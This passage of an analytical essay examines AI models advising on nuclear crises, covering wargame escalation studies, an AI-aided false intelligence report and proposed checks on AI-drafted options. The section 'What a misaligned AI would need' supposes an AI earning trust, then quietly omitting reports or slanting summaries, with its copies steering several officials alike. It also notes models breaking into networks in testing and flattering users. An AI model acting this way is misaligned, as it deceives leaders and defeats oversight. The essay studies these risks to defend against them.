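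In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

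The models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see that the answer could change. Consistency does not guarantee caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers, with agreement on 72 per cent of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 per cent.

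The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the researchers' attempts to raise the pressure. On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues sensibly decline to call this bias, since these governments have different nuclear policies and an advisor ought to know that. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

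Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it recommended against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the seven other models did.

Choosing from five options is a narrow test of an advisor, who might want to bargain, consult an ally or ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how often experts would recommend a nuclear threat in these scenarios, or whether the same expert would give the same answer five times.

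According to Rivera and colleagues, the benchmark is a joint project of the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that works on military decision systems for the US government. Scale AI therefore has an interest in the results of such tests, though the team has published the scenarios and answers for others to check. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presented the project publicly on 3 December, states that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

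### How much the wording matters

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the eight-country game with one change to the instructions. Before acting, each country's model had to write down its private thoughts about how to de-escalate and reduce risk. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and there were no nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by up to 48 per cent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

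The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Its evidence for this is thin, because it tested only one small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs of each version. The score also ignored whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that conceded everything would have scored very well. If one sentence can make a model much more peaceful, another might make it more warlike.

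Instructions can also backfire. In the Taiwan Strait game, the president told the players to prioritize protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects in newer models. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant increase.

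The strangest result concerns language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made each model the strategic advisor to a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions included nothing about civilians or ethics. The table gives launch rates for four of the nine models, each rate based on 30 runs.

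| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

In Japanese, the Claude models often brought up moral costs or the loss of millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have shaped what the models learned. But five of the nine models showed no effect of language, and four of those recommended a launch almost every time. Switching from English could also make a launch more likely, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which launched in every winning game in French, compared with about half in English.

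Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the winning game in English and told it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. This is good evidence that the language of reasoning matters, but a poor basis for a safety measure, because the same model had launched in 40 per cent of runs with no instruction about reasoning. Most of the gap arose because the instruction to reason in English made the model more aggressive.

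### Why the same model looks both cautious and reckless

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's game, and it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every situation and language Touchent tested. These results all come from the same model, so differences between companies' models cannot explain the variation.

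Some of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of at least one use in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent, which is still well below 64 per cent.

The rest of the difference probably comes from whether the game rewarded winning. In Payne's game, force gained territory and territory decided the winner. Touchent told the models that their leadership expected them to win, and a launch was certain to achieve that. The scenarios by Jensen and colleagues had no score or winner. The length of the game cannot be the main cause, because Touchent's models made only one decision. Calling the model an advisor doesn't seem to help much either, since Touchent's models had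 that title and most of them still recommended a launch.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also differed in whether the enemy could retaliate, how many options the model had and how the instructions described the crisis. None of these studies ran the same crisis with and without a winner, though that would be easy to do. If the explanation is right, an official who asks how to prevail in a crisis might get much more aggressive advice than one who asks what the country should do.

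In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models four crisis simulations based on real events and compared the models' choices with human results. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds but then drifted away from the human choices. The models mostly justified their decisions by appealing to stability and cooperation, whereas those in Payne's game often wrote about exploiting an opponent's weakness. The drift is a reason to test models over several rounds as well as on single questions, because a model that gives sensible advice on the first day of a crisis may not do so on the fifth.

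### Later tests and newer models

By December 2026, newer models had replaced the ones in all of these studies, and researchers had run few tests on the replacements. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another game in September, in which AI players took both sides of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games. Without knowing the cause, researchers can't assume that a newer model will have the same fault or a milder one.

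One informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), did use a newer generation of models. It asked them whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. The question did not mention nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States against China, and never when playing China against the United States.

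This result comes from a blog post with small samples, but it fits the finding by Jensen and colleagues that country names matter. The pattern is harder to excuse as knowledge of national policy, because the scenario was otherwise identical and the civilians' nationality has no obvious bearing on whether to save one's own city. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show the pattern. A government that tested one of these models and then deployed the other would have learned very little from the test about the advice it would get.

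## Would an AI be one voice among many, or could it shape the options a leader sees?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to help produce the report. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

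In the reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship, the AI model's work reached U.S. commanders as an ordinary intelligence report. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, considers this a more realistic danger than a rogue AI, because a person was supervising the model the whole time. The title overstates the incident, since boarding a ship is not a war. The account also relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and it is unclear how much of the error came from the model and how much from the analyst. But if the account is right, an AI affected a confrontation between nuclear powers without any senior official consulting it.

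### What governments use and what they have promised

Most of the known uses are in staff work. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel a version of Google's Gemini. The announcement mentioned research, formatting documents and analysing images. The State Department has its own chatbot for drafting and summarising. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 committed the government to adopting the most capable AI for national security. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) supports this policy.

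The American military also uses AI to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data. With it, twenty people in one army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Finding targets is very different from advising a president, but a smaller staff also leaves fewer people who might notice an error.

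No public document shows a language model taking part in a leader's crisis meetings. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) cites a 2018 RAND Corporation study for the view that an AI could be an advisor by 2040. Informal advice may come much sooner, because any official with access to a chatbot can ask it what to recommend.

Governments have made promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes after a leader has seen the options. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending this agreement to every nuclear-armed state. Russia would be hard to persuade. Until January 2025 it had refused to discuss any measure to reduce nuclear risk unless the talks also covered Ukraine, according to the Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started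 by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*.

The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the documents that inform it. The United States, Britain and France had promised slightly more in 2022, when they committed to human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. An intelligence summary could fall under "informing", but the promise requires only that a human be involved, as an analyst was in the report on the Chinese ship. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, likewise said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

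### Reasons to expect one voice among many

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and are very unlikely even to ask one for advice about a nuclear strike. The first claim is persuasive. Kennedy and Eisenhower both refused their generals, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a recommendation from software that he would have rejected from the Joint Chiefs. The second matters less, because a leader can receive an AI's work without asking for it.

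Other sources could also expose an AI's mistakes. American presidents hear from several intelligence agencies, the military, diplomats and allies, and these often disagree, as McCone and his own analysts did over Cuba. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes nuclear use as the end of a long process with many interdependent systems. Someone can catch an error at each step, though each step can also introduce new ones.

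People also often distrust machines, sometimes wrongly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

All of this depends on having enough advisors who know different things. ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that President Trump's reduced National Security Council left fewer experts to shape Iran policy and bypassed the usual planning between departments. A small staff has more reason to rely on an AI and fewer people to contradict the AI.

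### Steering by the list of options

Officials were steering leaders with lists of options long before computers could write them. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger described one way to do this, in which staff offer three options and put the one they want in the middle. He joked that the classic list would be nuclear war, the present policy and surrender.

According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars*, the military gave President Barack Obama several possible troop increases for Afghanistan in 2009 but treated only one, of about 40,000, as serious. Obama complained that he really had one option, then settled on 30,000 and dictated his own terms.

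The method can also backfire. In January 2020 The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Pentagon had given Trump a list of responses to attacks by Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. The most extreme was killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which the officials did not expect him to choose. Trump first ordered strikes on a militia, then chose to kill Soleimani a few days later. If the report is accurate, the drafters failed to steer Trump where they wanted, but still greatly influenced his decision by including that option.

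The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions. If an AI drafted such a menu, its bias would be harder to allow for than that of Kissinger's staff, because a model's leaning can change with the wording of a question. McCone's colleagues knew he was a hawk and could discount what he said accordingly.

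Several people might also use the same model. Suppose the defence secretary's staff, the intelligence agencies and the national security adviser all use it to summarise the same reports. If it leaves out a sign that the adversary wants to negotiate, three officials will arrive at the meeting believing there is no such sign, and the leader will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, worries instead that an AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". There is some evidence for this. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to adjust their answers to match what users believed. Such an assistant would fail a leader in much the same way as an intelligence service that is afraid to report bad news, even though it has no policy of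 its own to promote.

These two dangers partly offset each other. A model that flatters its users would give a hawk hawkish papers and a dove dovish ones, so the advisors would disagree more. False agreement is more likely when the model leaves the same thing out of everyone's papers.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information. Participants in a workshop on an imagined Taiwan crisis, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), pointed out that AI systems produce data as well as sort it, and that officials would have to spend precious time checking the results. An overloaded official will probably rely even more on summaries, which another AI may have written.

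### Seven advisors and one source

Suppose a leader must choose between two courses, only one of which is right, and follows the majority of seven advisors. If each advisor judges independently and is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 87 per cent of the time.

Suppose an AI has misled some advisors so thoroughly that they always back the wrong course. At least four of the others must then be right for the majority to be right. With one misled advisor, the chance that at least four of the remaining six are right is 15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶, or about 74 per cent.

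| Advisors who always back the wrong course | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| One | 74% |
| Two | 53% |
| Three | 24% |

The first misled advisor lowers the group's chance of choosing the right course by 13 percentage points, and the third by 29. A mistaken AI that speaks only for itself is like one misled advisor, and the group will usually still choose correctly. If the AI has persuaded three advisors, the group can choose wrongly even though the other four were not misled. If the right course is not on the list of options, the group has no chance of choosing it, however good the advisors are.

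Agreement among advisors is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same source, and a leader cannot tell from the agreement alone whether they do. For example, a leader might face two courses that are equally likely to be right beforehand, and have seven advisors who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisors judge independently and all recommend the same course, the chance that they are right is 0.7⁷ ÷ (0.7⁷ + 0.3⁷), or 99.7 per cent. If they all repeat one summary that is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance is still 70 per cent.

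Real leaders do not decide by counting votes. Kennedy was close to alone in wanting to trade away the Jupiter missiles, and he made the trade anyway. Advisors also talk to each other, so one who was always wrong would soon lose credibility. A list of options can also change if there is time to reconsider it. Nobody took up the idea of a trade when Kennedy first raised it, but he could bring it back nine days later because the crisis was not over. The zero in the example is therefore most realistic when a leader has to decide in minutes from a prepared list.

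### How people respond to an AI that disagrees

An AI could also be useful as a dissenter, because it has no career to protect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who used an online chat to discuss whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one. The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus.

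Each group held two discussions, one without an AI and one in which a language model joined in after every eight messages. In half the groups, the model made its own arguments against the majority. In the rest, the junior member could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own so that the seniors would not know who had objected.

The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI's arguments did little to change them. Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments. But when it passed on their messages, they felt less safe disagreeing, with an average rating of 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 without the AI. They had watched the seniors ignore their ideas, which one senior explained by saying, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

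The participants were mostly young Koreans with little at stake, and there was no right answer, so nobody can say whether the seniors were wrong to ignore the AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment by the same team, also found that an AI that argued made people more satisfied. Its 48 participants seem to be half of the same 96, so it probably isn't separate confirmation. The juniors' average safety rating with the AI, and the spread of their ratings, match those in the later study to two decimal places.

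Earlier research is mixed on how much an AI influences a group. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which an AI stayed on the edge of the discussion despite its nominally equal standing, and others in which groups relied on AI too much. The AI's role may explain some of the difference, because people can easily dismiss an AI that argues with them, while one that supplies the facts may influence them before any argument begins.

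Kahn and colleagues studied how people treat an AI's advice when it contradicts what they see. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An advisor, described as an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

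In the easier rounds with an AI, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. In both groups, participants did not switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as aversion to algorithms, but judging by the number of trials, the figure appears to include people whose first answer was already correct.

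Training may partly explain the cadets' encouraging results, but they also had a reference guide for telling the aircraft apart. An official reading a summary of a thousand reports has nothing comparable to check it against. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the advisor had been through extensive testing, which is sensible if the description is true. But earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking.

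Language models can also persuade people in conversation. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported an experiment in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The same year Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence their answers. The model was more successful than the humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers.

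Most people in these experiments were alone at a computer and had little reason to resist. A defence secretary has rivals with a motive to point out mistakes. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an analyst drafting a paper alone than about the meeting that discusses it.

### What a misaligned AI would need

A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers and users did not intend, would need access to important documents to shape the options a leader sees. A chatbot that only formats slides could do little. One that summarises intelligence for several departments could leave out a report, describe an adversary's offer as a trick, or attach a pessimistic estimate to an option that conflicted with its goals, all without making a false statement that somebody could easily disprove.

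It would also need trust, which it could earn most easily by being right about nearly everything. An AI that gave excellent advice for two years but slanted a single paper would be more dangerous than the advisor in the worked example who always backs the wrong course. That advisor is therefore a poor model of such an AI.

To steer a group, an AI would have to push in the same direction each time. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often gave different recommendations when asked the same question again, which would weaken any such attempt. But a model with a settled goal might be more consistent, and its copies could push several officials in the same direction without communicating, because they would all share that goal.

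Finally, an AI could shape the options a leader sees only if nobody checked its work against another source. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials found the error, but only just in time.

There is no public evidence that any model has slanted national-security advice to further its own aims. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models broke into other organisations' networks during testing, incidents that Biddle compares to a missile veering off course. These incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do things its developers did not intend, but weaker evidence that one would pursue a hidden political aim for months, because that also requires persistence.

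Slovic and Lin are right that an AI could contribute to a disaster without intending to steer the decision. A careless summary and a dishonest one can be identical, so officials could not tell which they had from a single summary, though they might be able to from a hundred. Ordinary errors should fall on both sides of an argument unless the model has a built-in bias, while deliberate steering would keep favouring one side. An auditor would have to compare the summaries with the original reports to find either pattern.

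### Checks on the papers behind a decision

Using models from different companies would give only partial protection against a shared source. It would probably help against a hidden goal, which two companies' models are unlikely to share, but it would help less against ordinary mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of several hundred language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A leader should therefore not treat agreement among three models as confirmation from three independent sources.

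Reading the original reports is a better check, but nobody could read them all. An official could read a random sample, plus every report behind a claim that might lead to the use of force. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials would have asked what evidence there was about the cargo before planning to board. In a crisis that lasts a week, one person on each staff could do this full time.

Staff could also write their own options before looking at an AI's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice from an AI when the system made them stop and think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. The participants disliked the systems that helped them most, so busy officials might soon abandon the practice. The AI could still suggest options that nobody had considered, which is its main benefit, but it should not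 be allowed to remove any.

Labelling the passages of a paper that an AI wrote lets readers be suspicious of them, but it could weaken a correct warning as well as a misleading summary. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment knew which messages came from the AI, and some ignored them for that reason. Labelling still seems worthwhile for summaries and lists of options, because without it readers would unknowingly give a model's text the same authority as an analyst's.

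Governments could also keep a log of every question staff put to the model and every draft it produced. Unlike meeting minutes, the log would show when an option disappeared and whether a person or the model had removed it. It would be useful during a long crisis only if someone were assigned to read it.

None of these checks would fit into the few minutes a president might have after a warning of missile attack. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present warning information. Engineers would have to test that software, and planners would have to decide which options go into the president's book, long before any warning.
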